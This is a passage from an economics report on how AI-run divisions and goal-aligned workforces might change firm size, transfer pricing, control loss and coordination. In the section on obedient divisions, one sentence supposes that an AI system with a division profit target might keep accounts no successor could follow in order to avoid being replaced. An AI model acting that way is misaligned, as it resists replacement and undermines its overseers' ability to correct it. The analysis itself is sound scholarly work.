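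Share prices seem to support this. Researchers compare a diversified company's market value with what its divisions would be worth as independent companies. Suppose a company has two divisions with sales of 100 each, in industries where independent companies trade at 1.5 times and 0.5 times their sales. The divisions should be worth 200 together. If the market values the whole company at 172, it trades at a *diversification discount* of 14%. Philip Berger and Eli Ofek put the average discount for American companies at 13 to 15%, and Rajan and colleagues put it at 9.6%, though some companies in their sample traded at a premium.

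José Manuel Campa and Simi Kedia (2002) and Belén Villalonga (2004) replied that companies don't diversify at random. A company whose main business is declining has more reason to enter a new one than a thriving company does, so its low value may have helped cause the diversification. When they corrected for this, the discount shrank, and in some estimates it became a premium. Their argument weakens the case that diversification destroys value, but it doesn't explain why a division's investment would change after a spin-off.

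Even a real discount wouldn't prove that head office had put money in the wrong divisions. Brusco and Panunzi's *Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets* shows that a discount can arise even when head office always sends money to the best division. Managers who enjoy controlling funds work less hard if they expect head office to take what they earn and give it to another division. Sensible intervention can therefore cause the weakened incentives that Williamson described.

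Competition seems to limit the waste. *Mis-allocation Within Firms* (Doerr, Marin and colleagues, 2020) finds that exporters have a smaller discount than other diversified companies, and that competition from imports reduces misallocation in American companies.

### Eight windfalls at one conglomerate

Researchers can learn little from share prices and published accounts about how managers obtain funds. Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner (2010), in *Opening the Black Box*, obtained the internal accounts of a multinational with more than 100,000 employees, five divisions and 20 business units. They could compare what each unit planned to invest with what it invested between 2002 and 2006.

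The company began planning its budgets each January and negotiating them in February, and the executive board settled them in October or November. The units still asked for too much, and about five times in six they invested less than their budget allowed. Over-budgeting gave them room to spend more if money became available later.

In six of the quarters, head office sold stakes in other companies, mostly in unrelated industries, and took in an average of €938 million each time. The units had not planned on this money and did not make the decision to sell. Glaser and colleagues could therefore study who got the money with little worry that the units' needs had prompted the sales.

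They also measured how well connected the 43 unit managers were. One index covered a manager's career at the company, including how long she had held a senior post and how long she had worked in the same unit as someone who later joined the executive board. Another recorded whether she shared a native language, a country of residence, a university or a field of study with the chief executive. Other indices came from a survey, answered by only 20 managers, about such things as lunches with the division head.

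Connections made no detectable difference to the planned budgets but a large difference to the windfalls. After an average windfall, a unit invested about 2% more than in a normal quarter if its manager ranked a quarter of the way up the career index, and 39% more if its manager ranked three quarters of the way up. The other five indices gave similar or larger gaps.

Managers told the researchers that approval was easier to get when the company had plenty of cash, partly because executives feared that large cash holdings would attract activist shareholders. Units couldn't claim each other's unspent budgets, but any manager could ask for a share of a windfall, and one who didn't ask would lose it to another.

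Better management doesn't seem to explain why the well-connected managers got special treatment. Glaser and colleagues found no sign that their units grew faster, and the result held when they allowed for managers with degrees from top universities or seats on other companies' boards. The published version, *Opening the black box* (2013), also reports that the units of powerful managers later performed worse. The study covers one company, and nobody assigned connections at random, so the percentages may not carry over to other firms. The contrast between budgets and windfalls is still informative because the same managers, with the same connections, got special treatment only when the formal procedure was loose.

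In a study of business groups, Keum (2023) concludes that putting rival managers in charge of clearly separate lines of business may reduce internal politics but not end it.

### Two obedient divisions

In all of these cases, somebody wants something for herself, such as a larger division or a better job elsewhere, but divisions can also conflict without such personal motives.

Suppose a company makes chips in one division and phones in another. Each phone needs one chip, which costs 20 to make, and there are no other costs. If the company sells *Q* phones, it can charge *P* = 100 − *Q* for each. A single decision-maker would sell 40 phones at 60 and make a profit of 40 × 40 = 1,600.

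Now the chief executive puts an AI system in charge of each division and orders it to maximize that division's own profit. Both systems obey completely and have no other goal. The chip division sets a *transfer price*, the price one division charges another, and the phone division decides how many chips to buy.

If the transfer price is *t*, the phone division earns (100 − *Q* − *t*)*Q*, which is greatest when *Q* = (100 − *t*)/2. The chip division can work this out, so it expects to earn (*t* − 20)(100 − *t*)/2, which is greatest when *t* = 60. At that price the phone division buys 20 chips and sells the phones at 80. The chip division earns 40 × 20 = 800 and the phone division earns 20 × 20 = 400. Their total of 1,200 is 400 less than the company could have made, and customers pay a higher price and buy half as many phones.

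If the phones then passed through a separate sales division with a profit target of its own, the company would do worse still.

| Divisions with their own profit target | Price to customers | Phones sold | Company profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one decision-maker) | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Chips and phones | 80 | 20 | 1,200 |
| Chips, phones and sales | 90 | 10 | 700 |

Dai expected a merged chip and phone maker to gain by using its own chips at cost. It does gain, but it loses part of that gain when it tells the two divisions to act like separate firms.

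A human manager whose bonus depended on the chip division's profit would also charge 60, so the company's accounts would look the same. The company could solve that problem by replacing her with someone who cared only about its total profit, but replacing one obedient AI system with another would change nothing, because the order itself causes the loss. In this report's terms, the two divisions stop being goal-aligned as soon as they adopt their targets, since each prefers outcomes that the other doesn't. A goal-aligned workforce removes conflicts that come from private interests, but conflicts that come from targets return whenever someone gives parts of the organization separate targets.

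The same is true of investment. A goal-aligned motorcycle manager has no reason to polish a résumé, and a goal-aligned perfume manager protects the brand without being paid to. But if head office orders the perfume division to maximize perfume profit, its manager again has a reason to sell the cheap scent. An AI manager probably couldn't threaten to leave for another employer, so it would lack the bargaining power that managers have in Scharfstein and Stein's main model. But they also consider managers who make themselves hard to replace, for example by keeping accounts that no successor could follow. An AI system with a target for its division's future profit might have a reason to do that if it expected its successor to pursue the target less well.

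The divisions in the example needn't trade at a single price per chip. If the phone division agrees to pay 20 for each chip plus a fixed 1,000, it orders 40 chips and keeps 600, the chip division gets 1,000, and both do better than before. Two obedient divisions should find a deal like this if each knows the other's costs. If only the chip division knows what a chip costs, it can gain by overstating the cost, and the phone division will order too few. Separate targets are therefore most harmful when the divisions also have different information.

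### Why assign separate targets

The simplest remedy is to tell every division to maximize the company's total profit. The transfer price then stops mattering, because the phone division counts the true cost of 20 no matter what it is charged. A company might still prefer a separate target for each division.

Head office gives each unit a profit target mainly because it can't know enough to direct every unit itself or to judge each one's decisions. The target lets it leave the details to the people or systems on the spot.

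Separate profit figures for each division also make it easier to tell who is doing well. Suppose the company's total profit rises or falls by 200 a year for reasons nobody controls, and better management of the chip division would add 10. That improvement would hardly ever be noticeable in the total. The division's own profit might rise or fall by only 15 for outside reasons, so the improvement would be noticeable much sooner. This would matter as much for AI systems as for people, since a company that wants to train a system on its results needs them to depend mostly on what the system did. Charging the phone division exactly 20 per chip would restore the 1,600, but the chip division's profit would then always be zero, and head office would learn nothing from it.

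An owner who isn't sure that the workforce shares her goal has a further reason to score each division on its own profit. A phone division scored this way will complain if its chips cost too much, whereas two divisions scored only on their total profit have less reason to report each other's waste. This rivalry can lead to bad transfer prices, but it also gives the owner information she couldn't easily get otherwise.

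How much this information costs the company depends on whether the phone division can buy the chip elsewhere. If other manufacturers sell the same chip for 30, the chip division can't charge more than that. The phone division then buys 35 chips and sells its phones at 65, and the company earns 45 × 35 = 1,575. It loses only 25, which may be a fair price for knowing how each division is doing. The company loses the full 400 when the phone division can't buy the chip anywhere else, and Williamson thought that kind of dependence gave two businesses a reason to merge.

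## Costs that remain when nobody's interests conflict

If the chip and phone divisions both maximize the company's total profit, they have no reason to fight over the transfer price. But the phone division still doesn't know what a chip costs to make until someone takes the time to tell it. The theory of teams, which Jacob Marschak introduced in the 1950s and developed with Roy Radner, studies organizations in this position. Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. This is stricter than goal alignment, because people with the same goals can still interpret the same facts differently, whereas members of a team would always agree if they knew the same things.

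Suppose a factory can fill one rush order a day. The company's north and south offices each have a customer who wants to place a rush order, and each order is equally likely to be worth 100 or 40. Each office has to answer its customer before it can speak to the other office. If both accept, the factory fills the better order, and cancelling the other costs 40.

A single mind that saw both orders would accept the better one and earn 85 a day on average. If the offices decide without conferring and each accepts only orders worth 100, they earn an average of 75 from orders and lose 10 to cancellations, leaving 65. Their best rule is for the north office to accept every order and the south office none, which earns 70. Both offices want the same thing and neither makes a mistake, but they still earn 15 less than the single mind. They could phone each other first, which is worth doing if the delay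 costs less than 15 a day in lost customers.

In general, member *i* of a team sees *yᵢ* and chooses an action *aᵢ(yᵢ)*. Together, the members' rules maximize the expected value of one payoff *u(a₁, …, aₙ, θ)*, where *θ* is everything outside their control. A single mind could let every action depend on all of the *y*'s, but it could also copy any rule the team uses, so the team can never do better and usually does worse.

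### Knowing what the others will do

The rule would work equally well if the south office accepted everything and the north office nothing, so the two sales offices also need to know which version they are following. If both accept everything, they earn only 45, and if neither accepts anything, they earn nothing. Head office can prevent both mistakes with one message, so unified control helps here.

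Getting everyone to do the same thing can be hard too. Suppose a product launch succeeds only if every department is ready on time. Being ready costs each department 40, and a successful launch is worth 50 to each. Every department gains if they all get ready. But if a department expects even one other to be late, it should save the 40, since the launch will fail anyway.

With two departments, the launch is worth 100, so each should get ready if it thinks the other is at least 40% likely to. With ten, the launch is worth 500, and a department needs only an 8% chance that all nine others will be ready. But any of the nine could be late, so it needs to be about 76% sure of each one. With a hundred departments, it needs to be about 95% sure of each. A larger group therefore needs more confidence in each member, even though the launch is worth more. It can build this confidence by starting small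 and adding departments that have seen the others deliver.

Merging two teams can destroy the shared understanding each has built up. The car maker's staff may mark a part "urgent" when it is a day late, while the handle maker's staff use the word only when a production line is about to stop. After the merger, each side misreads the other's honest reports until they learn a common vocabulary.

### Instructions that change on the way down

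Williamson later dropped control loss as his explanation of why firms stop growing, but his 1967 model of it is still useful for an organization that is run from the top. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes the model at length. Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. He expected some loss even when everyone's objectives were "perfectly consonant", because people misunderstand, forget and leave things out.

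In a firm with seven levels, instructions from the top take six steps to reach the bottom. If each step preserves 90% of what the superior intended, the workers at the bottom carry out 0.9⁶, or 53%, of what the top wanted. If each step preserves 99%, they carry out 94%.

To find the best size for a firm, Williamson weighed this loss against the extra output of a larger firm. Suppose each manager supervises seven people and earns 1.4 times as much as each of them. Each production worker earns 40, and all the levels of management together add about 10 per worker. A worker who did exactly what top managers intended would produce output worth 100 after costs other than pay.

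| Hand-downs | Production workers | Intent preserved | Profit per worker | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 66% | 15.6 | 37,000 |
| 5 | 16,807 | 59% | 9.0 | 152,000 |
| 6 | 117,649 | 53% | 3.1 | 370,000 |
| 7 | 823,543 | 48% | −2.2 | −1,787,000 |

This firm should stop growing at about 118,000 workers. If each hand-down preserved 99%, the firm would still gain from growth after twelve hand-downs, when it would need 14 billion production workers. A small change in the loss at each level therefore determines whether the limit matters.

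Other models of hierarchy differ on whether firm size has a limit. Goubko and Mishin review several in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*. Martin Beckmann counted only managers' pay, which rises roughly in proportion to the size of the firm, and concluded that it can't limit growth. Yingyi Qian included control loss but let the firm choose how hard its managers work, and found that profit keeps rising with size. In Goubko and Mishin's own model, there may or may not be a limit, depending partly on how fast a manager's workload grows with the size of her unit.

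The evidence that messages degrade as people pass them on comes mostly from psychology. Frederic Bartlett had people pass on stories by word of mouth, and found that names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings. In a similar test, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's drawing, and an owl became a recognizable cat. The participants in these experiments had no reason to deceive anyone, but each received only the previous person's version. A company can send the original document to everyone, and then the number of levels matters much less.

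Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think that the loss eventually ruins every organization. They simulated a boss and a perfectly honest subordinate who exchange orders and reports with small random errors. In eight of ten runs, control suddenly collapsed and did not recover. Control never collapsed in an earlier version, in which the quality of a report fell only in proportion to the quality of the request for it. They thought proportional damage unrealistic, so they made poor requests do more damage than that, citing experiments like Bartlett's. They admit that the simulation proves nothing, and the collapses depend heavily on this one assumption about how errors compound.

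### Why combining information takes time

Even if no message were garbled, someone would still have to read and combine the reports. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) models managers as information processors with limited capacity. He judges an organization by how many processors it uses and by the delay between receiving information and acting on it.

Van Zandt (1994) explains the idea with a simple case in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*. A company wants to find the largest of eight numbers, and each manager can compare two numbers in one step. Four managers compare the eight numbers in pairs, two compare the four winners, and one compares the last two, which takes three steps. With enough managers, a thousand numbers take ten steps and a million take twenty. A manager working alone would need 999,999 steps for the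 million, so hiring more managers saves a lot of time. But however many the company hires, it can't finish in fewer than twenty steps, because the later comparisons have to wait for the earlier ones.

In this example, all the managers share one memory and communicate without extra work. In Radner's own model, each message takes an extra step of work, so splitting a job among more managers gets it done faster but takes more work in total.

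*Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) shows how the time needed to process information can limit the scale of an organization with no conflicts of interest. Suppose 1,024 companies each have two possible projects and can afford one. If comparing two projects takes a day, they can all decide in one day. If the companies merge and want the best 1,024 of all 2,048 projects, they need more than ten days. The merged company chooses better projects, since it can take both from one former company and none from another, but it chooses them later.

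In their main model, a company sells in *n* markets and has to forecast demand each day to set its total output. Suppose that combining two figures takes a day. The forecast can then use at most one figure from yesterday, two from the last two days, four from the last three, and so on. A company with one market can use yesterday's sales. A company with 64 markets that uses one figure from each must rely on figures at least seven days old for half of them.

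Whether this makes the large company worse off depends on what it is forecasting.

If demand in each market moves independently, the company can't learn about one market from the latest figures for the others. Van Zandt and Radner assume in this case that the loss from an error grows with its square. A company with unlimited processing capacity would then do equally well at any size, by forecasting each market as a small company would and adding the forecasts. Real managers take time to add up the forecasts, so a large company can't match the small ones' results. As it grows, its information about most markets gets so old that it does no better than a company that never looked at any data, and its best size is limited.

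If every market follows the same underlying demand, a large company does better. An ice-cream chain whose shops all depend on the weather can make the forecast that one shop would have made from yesterday's sales, then scale it up to serve every shop with no extra forecasting work. Van Zandt and Radner assume in this case that the harm from an error is proportional to the company's size. Returns to size then keep rising, despite the delay. When they mixed common and local demand, they found an example in which the smallest possible company was best, although a larger one would have been best without the limits on processing information.

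### Head office with old news

A company can delegate some decisions. Van Zandt considers a company that splits a resource, such as capital, among shops whose needs change gradually. If head office does this directly for 1,024 shops, its decisions rest on information 14 steps old. If it instead splits the resource among 32 divisions, and each division splits its share among 32 shops, the divisions' decisions rest on information only 9 steps old. This takes about 4% more calculation. But head office now waits for the divisions' reports, so its own decisions rest on information 18 steps old.

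If nine tenths of whatever makes a shop's needs unusual carries over from one step to the next, 39% of it remains after 9 steps, 23% after 14, and 15% after 18. As the company adds levels, the top has less to contribute, though the lower levels can still work well.

Van Zandt finds that if managers' time were free, there would be no limit on firm size, because even an office with old information adds a little value. If managers have to be paid, the head office of a large enough company costs more than it contributes. Van Zandt's *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* reaches the same conclusion and adds that the best hierarchies are smaller when conditions change faster.

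Delay limits how much head office should decide, which is not quite the same as limiting how much one owner can own. Van Zandt and Radner define a firm as an enterprise that makes its decisions jointly. By that definition, they are right that a large firm can't escape the delay by copying the organization of several small ones, because it would then be several small firms, whoever owned them. But an owner with a goal-aligned workforce could let 32 divisions run on their own, as Dai proposed, and close a head office that no longer paid for itself. Delay would leave her with less use for central control, but it would not make her ownership harmful.

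### Sending problems to the right person

Companies also save time when managers specialize. A manager who handles only insurance claims learns to read them quickly, but the company needs enough claims to keep her busy. Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont studied networks that process a steady flow of problems, where both the number processed and the delay on each one matter. Van Zandt notes that considering volume as well as delay can lead to more regular hierarchies than Radner's, whose fastest networks are lopsided. Specialization favors larger companies only until everyone has a full day's work of one kind.

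Luis Garicano's theory of knowledge hierarchies concerns expertise. Suppose each front-line worker meets ten problems a day, solves eight and passes the other two to an expert. An expert can handle twenty problems a day, so one can serve ten workers, and the company needs to train only one person in eleven as an expert. With a hundred workers it needs ten experts, and the cost per worker stays the same. With ten thousand workers it could also employ someone who handles only the rarest problems and would have too little to do in a small firm. Nothing in this example gets worse with size. Each expert's attention is limited, but the company can hire more experts as long as the workers know which one to ask.

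### What copying a worker removes

In *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that AI workers may avoid many of these costs. Copies of one model have identical weights, the numbers set by training, so they represent information in the same way. They can also pass on their complete working state, including every intermediate result, whereas a human worker would have to write a summary.

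In the example that opens the paper, a firm gains from dividing up work but loses as each member has more colleagues to coordinate with. A number *c* measures how well its members coordinate, and output per worker is highest at a size of 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1. With *c* at 0.75, the paper's figure for ordinary human specialists, the best size is 6. At 0.9 it is about 16, and at 0.99 it is 174. At 1 or above, output per worker never stops rising. The paper calls the formula somewhat ad hoc and says that whether AI will reach 1 is an empirical question. As in Williamson's model of control loss, the best size grows without limit as coordination approaches perfection, but it stays finite as long as coordination falls short.

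Copying reduces some of the problems in the earlier examples. Copies start with the same vocabulary, so two units running the same model should misunderstand the word "urgent" less often. They may also coordinate the product launch easily. If each copy knows that the others will reason as it does from the same facts, it can expect them to get ready whenever it does.

The two sales offices, though, could do worse, because they need to act differently and identical copies with identical instructions will tend to choose the same thing. They may both accept or both refuse. The company can fix this by numbering the copies if somebody foresees the problem.

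Copies also stop knowing the same things as soon as they start on different work. Suppose 1,000 agents each write 10,000 words of notes a day. They can share the notes perfectly, but each agent would have to read about 10 million words a day to know what all the others know. If the company doubled its staff to 2,000, each would have to read 20 million, and total reading would quadruple. The company could instead have each of the 1,000 agents write a daily summary of 100 words, which would cut each agent's reading to 100,000 words. But the agents wouldn't know what the summaries left out, so control loss would return.

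Liu (2026) argues in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* that the main cost of organizing AI agents is now contextual transaction cost, which includes the work of passing on and checking information and the meaning lost when an agent shortens it. Liu warns that this loss is dangerous because agents tend to treat summaries as authoritative. The evidence comes from simulated tasks and some runs with real models, and Liu offers it as support for the mechanism, not as an estimate of how AI systems in general perform.

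AI doesn't remove the delay either, because Van Zandt's example already assumes a shared memory and free communication. But AI can shorten each step. If each step takes a person a day, 14 steps take two weeks, but if each takes an AI agent a minute, they take 14 minutes. The delay would then no longer matter to a company whose customers change their habits over months, but it would matter about as much as before to one whose rivals use equally fast AI systems to change their prices every few minutes.

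The cost of computing has the same role as managers' wages in Van Zandt's model. As computing gets cheaper, a head office with old information can be worth its cost in a larger company, but the limit on size disappears only if computing is free. The cost of computing also gives the company a reason to keep something like Garicano's hierarchy, even though the company can copy an expert as easily as a beginner. Suppose a small model costs 1 per problem and solves 80% of them, and a large model costs 10 and solves them all. Sending every problem to the large model costs 10 per problem. Trying the small model first costs an average of 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, as long as the small model can detect its own failures.

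### Workers who make the same mistakes

A firm can catch mistakes by having a second worker check the first. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If two reviewers make their mistakes independently and both have to approve, 64% of good projects pass and only 9% of bad ones. If either can approve, 96% of good projects pass, but so do 51% of bad ones. Which rule is better depends on how many projects are bad and how much harm they do. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied organizations in this way, as structures that filter good decisions from bad ones.

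Suppose half the projects are good, a good one gains 20 and a bad one loses 30.

| Who decides | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Average gain per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | 3.50 |
| Either of two independent reviewers | 96% | 51% | 1.95 |
| Both of two independent reviewers | 64% | 9% | 5.05 |
| Two copies with identical mistakes | 80% | 30% | 3.50 |

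The second copy adds nothing in either arrangement, though it costs as much to run as the first. Real copies probably fall between the extremes, since they may see different evidence or vary from one attempt to the next. If the two agreed automatically half the time and judged independently otherwise, requiring both to approve would gain about 4.3, so half of the second reviewer's benefit would remain. Liu similarly argues that adding agents to a discussion doesn't add independent judgments if their errors are correlated, so the agents need different models, tools or evidence.

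Shared mistakes also concentrate risk. Suppose 100 divisions each have a 5% chance of making an error that costs 10. The expected loss is 50 whether or not the errors are related. If the errors are independent, the company will almost never lose more than 150. If every division runs the same model, so that either all of them make the error or none do, the company has a 5% chance of losing 1,000.

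This cost isn't entirely new, because people who trained together or read the same reports also make the same mistakes. It can also arise without unified control, since a hundred separate companies that all bought the same model would fail together just as surely. But separate companies can choose different models, while a head office that standardizes on one makes the choice for everyone.

That head office could use several different models to get independent checks, but it would then take on some of the coordination costs that identical copies avoid. The models may represent information differently, and the head office would have to check that they share the same goal.

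## Whether AI lowers the cost of managing more than the cost of trading

Dai and Patel expected AI to make firms much larger by making them cheaper to run. But under Coase's rule, a firm's size depends on how the cost of managing compares with the cost of buying from someone else, and AI may lower both. In the earlier example, a market exchange cost 10. Organizing the first exchange inside the firm cost 4, and each further one cost 1 more than the last, so the firm stopped at seven exchanges. If AI halves the cost of organizing, the firm grows to 17. If AI also halves the cost of using the market, the firm goes back to seven, and if the market cost falls to 3 instead, the firm shrinks to three.

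A firm therefore grows only if the cost of managing falls by a larger proportion than the cost of trading. AI could also change how fast a firm's cost of managing rises as it handles more exchanges. If managing the hundredth exchange cost 4, the same as the first, the firm would have no limit on its size as long as a market exchange cost more than 4, and no reason to exist if a market exchange cost less.

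### Contracts that imitate a merger

The reverse of Williamson's puzzle is why two firms can't just sign a contract to act as if they had merged. Crémer teaches this with an example from a 1978 paper by Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian, in which a desert oil well sends its oil to a refinery by pipeline and a coastal well sends its oil by boat. About 90% of his graduate students see that common ownership makes more sense for the pipeline than for the boat. The desert well, the pipeline and the refinery are nearly useless without one another, so if they had separate owners, each could hold out for more money. The coastal well's owner can hire another boat. The three owners in the desert could try to prevent holdouts with a contract, but it would be incomplete.

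AI could make it easier for the coastal well to find a boat, but easier search wouldn't help the desert well, which has only one pipeline to choose from. The desert well needs a better contract, and AI agents might provide one by thinking through more possibilities in advance and renegotiating within minutes when something unexpected happens.

AI negotiators would still represent owners who each want more of the oil money. Staff at the pipeline company who shared its owner's goals would press that owner's claims, as the car maker's staff would against an independent supplier. Goals shared between staff and owner therefore favour larger firms, while faster communication helps both managers and traders.

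### When workers coordinate better

Imas and colleagues describe how AI could remove the limit on firm size from the inside. In their opening example, each worker, human or AI, has some skill at coding, some skill at writing, and a coordination ability *y*, which is the number called *c* in the previous section. In a firm of *m* workers, output per worker is

*L* × exp(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)ʸ ÷ (1 + *m*).

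*L* is the team's competence, which combines the members' average coding skill and average writing skill, giving more weight to the weaker one. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of only 1.8, and so does a team of six such coders. Replacing three of them with writers who have the opposite scores brings both averages, and the team's competence, to 5. With *y* at 0.75, output per worker rises from 5.0 to 13.8. A team of people can therefore outproduce copies of an AI system that is more competent than any of them alone.

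The second term is the gain from dividing the work, which rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off. The term with *y* is what each worker gains by building on colleagues' work, and the final division accounts for each worker having to spread their attention over more colleagues. Together, the last two effects reduce output per worker as the firm grows if *y* is below 1, and raise it if *y* is above 1.

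The firm should add workers until the gain from dividing work further no longer covers the extra strain on attention. This happens when 1.75/(1 + *m*)² equals (1 − *y*)/(1 + *m*), so the best size is 1.75/(1 − *y*) − 1, or about 57 workers when *y* is 0.97. Competence doesn't affect the best size because it multiplies output by the same factor at every size. An AI system ten times as competent would make each firm ten times as productive without making it any larger.

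More competent AI can make firms smaller. Suppose a team of people has an average *y* of 0.78, so its best size is about 7. If the firm replaces half the people with AI systems that are better at the tasks but have a *y* of 0.60, the average falls to 0.69 and the best size falls to about 4.6.

The table gives output per worker at different sizes when competence is 1.

| Workers | *y* = 0.75 | *y* = 0.97 | *y* = 1.02 |
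|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| 57 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 7.6 |

As *y* gets close to 1, being the wrong size matters less. When *y* is 0.97, a firm of 1,000 produces only about 6% less per worker than a firm of 57. When *y* is 1.02, output per worker rises without limit as a firm grows, but a firm of a million still produces only about 15% more per worker than a firm of a thousand. A modest disadvantage that the formula leaves out, such as the risk of every division making the same mistake, could cancel that gain. If *y* were 1.2, the larger firm would produce about four times as much per worker, an advantage much harder to offset.

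### A sudden shift to giant firms

Imas and colleagues apply this to a case where firms can rent any number of copies of an AI system at a fixed price. They conclude that if the AI's *y* is just below 1, a growing market fills up with more firms, each with a tiny share. If it is just above 1, one AI firm produces nearly all the output in a very large market. A small improvement in coordination could therefore reorganize an industry that large improvements in competence had not changed much.

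The size of the market matters because a firm can't use its economies of scale if nobody will buy the extra output. In one of the paper's two example markets, buyers won't pay anything for more than 200 units, and human firms survive there after AI has passed the threshold. The shift is also less abrupt in a limited market. When *y* is 0.999, the best firm size is 1,749 workers, so a market that needs 1,500 workers would have a single firm, while one that needs 15 million would have more than 8,000. The paper proves the sudden jump only for a market that grows without limit.

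After the takeover, the giant firm's workforce can shrink again without reducing its control of the market. If coordination keeps improving, each copy produces more, but buyers don't want much more of the product, so the firm needs fewer copies to supply everyone.

The formula and the 1.75 in it are assumptions, not estimates from data on firms. The paper's other illustrations use values from 0.02 to 3. With *y* at 0.9, a value of 3 raises the best size from about 16 to 29, while 0.02 makes the smallest possible firm the best one. The threshold at 1 doesn't depend on this value, but it does depend on the assumption that the output of large firms grows as a fixed power of their size. Even if experiments with a hundred agents showed output rising faster than the number of agents, output might still rise more slowly than the number of agents when there are a million. According to the paper,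 regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts are also likely to hold back a real firm.

The model's largest omission for comparing managing with trading is trade between firms. Its firms sell to consumers but can't buy from one another, so a coder who needs some writing done has to join the same firm as a writer. The model therefore leaves out one way AI could shrink firms, by making outside suppliers cheaper to use.

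### When local knowledge can travel

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because people on the spot hold much of the knowledge it depends on and often can't put it into words. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this objection by turning local know-how into transferable data and letting head office process far more of it. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

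Grossman and Hart argued that ownership affects how hard people work on things that no contract can specify. Suppose each manager in a chain of two cafés can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes. If only the manager can hold that knowledge, she should own her café. Head office can't use the café's ovens well without knowing what she knows, so owning them doesn't lead it to work harder, but she puts in less effort if she doesn't own them.

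If AI can capture the knowledge, head office can own both the knowledge and the ovens. Let *λ* be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and let *α* be the share of the value without coordination that a manager could get on her own. Central ownership is better whenever *λ* is greater than 1 + 3*α*. If *α* is 0.2, coordination has to raise the value of extra effort by more than 60% for central ownership to be better.

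Head office also needs enough attention to coordinate everything it owns. In a chain of *N* similar cafés where it can process only *K*, central ownership is sure to be better if

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés, an *α* of 0.2 and a head office that can follow only 20 of them, a *λ* above 6 is enough for central ownership to be better. If AI lets head office follow all 100, a *λ* above 1.2 is enough. These are only sufficient conditions, so central ownership may be better even when the gain from coordination is smaller.

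A goal-aligned manager would strengthen their case. The condition includes *α* because a human manager makes less effort when she has no business of her own to fall back on. A manager who cared only about the total would work just as hard without one, so any gain from coordination would favour central ownership.

But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also assume that coordination produces gains only when head office owns the assets. Independent cafés in their model can't share a forecasting service or plan their deliveries together, however cheap AI makes doing so. They do admit that if AI packages what head office knows, an independent café could have the chain's expertise without joining the chain. They still expect central ownership to win where the cafés depend heavily on one another.

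They also think that contracts between machines will stay incomplete, partly because the machines create situations nobody planned for. Incomplete contracts limit how far AI can solve the reverse puzzle, but they also give local AI agents a reason to keep some decisions for themselves.

### When buying gets cheaper too

Other writers start from the cost of using markets. According to Imas and colleagues, Shahidi and colleagues speculate in a 2025 paper about whether AI agents could remove the costs of searching and contracting and bring about a "Coasean singularity". If those costs fell and the cost of managing did not, firms would shrink under Coase's rule. In the opening example, if the market cost were 3 and costs inside the firm did not change, nothing would be worth organizing there.

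In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) assume that AI lowers both the cost of managing and the cost of trading. They are founders of a company that builds software for businesses using AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. They start with the work of connecting suppliers' systems. If 50 suppliers each need a separate connection to every other, there are 1,225 connections to maintain. If they all use one standard interface, 50 are enough.

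Someone still has to check the suppliers' work. This remains easy if the buyer can apply the same tests to each supplier separately. But in a bank's central ledger, where every entry has to agree with the others, the amount of checking grows with the number of pairs of suppliers, so splitting up the work loses its advantage.

Klein and Wieczorek argue that whether AI makes firms larger or smaller depends on how quickly knowledge goes out of date. Suppose keeping up with changes in tax law costs a firm 100 a year, while a specialist who spreads that cost over 50 clients charges each of them 2. If using the specialist costs another 120 in searching, negotiating and checking, the firm does the work itself. If AI cuts that 120 to 20, the firm hires the specialist. In a slow-moving field where keeping up costs only 10 a year, the firm still does better on its own. They therefore expect AI to enlarge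 firms in areas like logistics and manufacturing and to break them up in areas like law, medicine and software.

The tax example explains why one specialist should serve many clients, but not why the specialist should be independent. A large firm could buy it and tell it to keep serving everyone, as Williamson pointed out about suppliers with economies of scale. Part of Klein and Wieczorek's answer is that a market replaces a poor supplier quickly, while a firm is slow to replace a poor team because of office politics, past spending and concern for people's careers. A goal-aligned workforce would remove the politics and the career concerns. Their other reasons would still apply, such as the difficulty of testing every update against the rest of a large firm's systems, but a head office could avoid much of that difficulty by letting the specialist update on its own schedule.

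In fast-moving fields, they expect many small specialists and a few very large companies that set the standards and send work to the specialists. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, point out that such a company can decide which specialists customers see, how to rank them and when to replace them with its own product. A specialist may then be legally independent but have little say over its business.

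Hydari and Muzaffar also see a limit to how much work firms will send out. An audit firm can let an outside agent extract figures from documents, because the figures are easy to check and the agent's supplier can take responsibility for mistakes. The firm can't so easily send out the decision to sign the accounts, because somebody has to defend that decision later. Lower trading costs may therefore lead the firm to send out the extraction but keep the decision to sign. Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate this theory with examples but haven't tested it on data.

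### What earlier technology did

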